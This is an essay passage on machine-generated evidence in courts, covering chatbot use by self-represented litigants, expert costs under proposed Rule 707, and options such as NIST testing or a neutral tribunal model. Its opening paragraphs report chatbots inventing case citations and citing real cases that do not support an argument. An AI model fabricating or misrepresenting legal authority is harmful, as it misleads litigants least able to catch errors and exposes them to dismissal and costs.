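People without lawyers also use chatbots to prepare court papers, and they are often the least able to spot a mistake. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a British taxpayer representing herself gave a tribunal nine decisions that supported her appeal against a penalty, and the tribunal concluded that an AI system had invented all of them. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri man without a lawyer filed a brief in which only two of 24 case citations were real. He blamed an online consultant he had hired. The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 toward the other side's legal costs.

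Current chatbots can look up a case before citing it, so invented citations should be easier to avoid. But they can still cite a real case that doesn't support the argument, and a layperson may not notice. Chatbots are safer for tasks that users can check, such as finding a deadline in a denial letter or a promise in a university's code of conduct.

Better documentation doesn't guarantee a fair hearing either. Orion Newby's parents easily got two detector results, but the family had to pay for a lawsuit before a judge ruled that Adelphi should have considered those results.

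### The cost of experts in small cases

Proving in court that a rival model is reliable can cost much more than running it. In a dispute over a $3,000 rental deposit, an expert who charges $400 an hour and spends 15 hours on the case would bill $6,000, twice the deposit.

According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, New Orleans trial lawyer Stephen Herman raised this problem at the January 2026 hearings on proposed Rule 707, which the judiciary has since sent back for further study. He warned that the costs could become "prohibitively expensive in many low-dollar cases", partly because parties would have to hire experts whom the jury might never hear. He also worried about custody, divorce and landlord-tenant cases, where many people have no lawyer. Few of these reach federal court, but states often copy the federal rules. Mary D'Agostino, another trial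 lawyer, told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules to expect more experts on both sides.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) nevertheless wanted to require an expert in nearly every case. It had sued Detroit's police over a wrongful arrest that followed a faulty facial recognition result. A police analyst who testified in that case didn't know which algorithms the software used and could only guess what the number under each photo meant. If courts let witnesses like him present such results to save money, defendants would have nobody to cross-examine who could explain them.

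Roth also thought requiring an expert would be appropriate. She acknowledged that this could in theory burden people who can't afford one, but said they could still rely on facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as Google Earth data or WebMD's lists of common symptoms. In a later comment, summarized in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), she added that the rule should add no expense because courts already hear these disputes whenever an expert relies on software.

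Her first answer doesn't help someone whose rival model's accuracy is in dispute. The second is true of parties who would have hired an expert anyway, but not of a tenant who planned to bring a printout. The models that people with little money can use come from mass-market AI companies, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the rule, expected those companies' output to meet the rule's standard "rarely, if ever".

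### Three ways to pay for a second opinion

Governments could fund experts for challengers. This would help in criminal cases, where defenders already know how to use experts, but it wouldn't quickly produce more independent specialists. If governments funded experts case by case, they would also pay for the same tests many times, and plea deals would keep some of the results from later defendants. Permanent technical staff in defender offices would be a better use of the money because they could apply what they learn in one case to the next. Students and benefit claimants would need a similar office, which few have.

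A shared testing laboratory would spread the cost further. NIST already tests facial recognition algorithms from many vendors, and the ACLU cited its work as evidence that police systems make more false matches for some groups than for others. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2021, would have had NIST set testing standards for forensic software more broadly. But a general test may not show how well a program worked in a particular case. A program that does well on clear photos may fail on a blurred one, and the laboratory may not have tested the version the police used. Even after extensive requests for evidence, the ACLU couldn't find out which version Detroit had run. Vendors would have to submit every version, and defense lawyers would need a way to request tests on samples like their clients'.

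The tribunal could also run a neutral model, much like the "trusted third party algorithm" that Almada proposed. Rich and poor challengers would then get the same second opinion, and neither side could shop for a favorable one. Public money would still be necessary, because the parties may otherwise have to pay. In ordinary US federal civil cases, they pay a court-appointed neutral expert's fee in shares that the judge sets.

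The objection to a neutral model is that its mistakes would recur in every case with official backing. In the earlier example of two detectors, the rival's errors had a correlation of 0.9 with those of the university's detector, and the rival cleared only 10 percent of wrongly flagged students. The other 90 percent would be worse off than if the tribunal had not run a second model, because the panel would probably treat the second flag as confirmation. A tribunal that bought its model from the university's vendor could easily create this problem. Before using any model, the tribunal should publish how often that model corrects the institution's known errors, and it should still let the student offer a different one.
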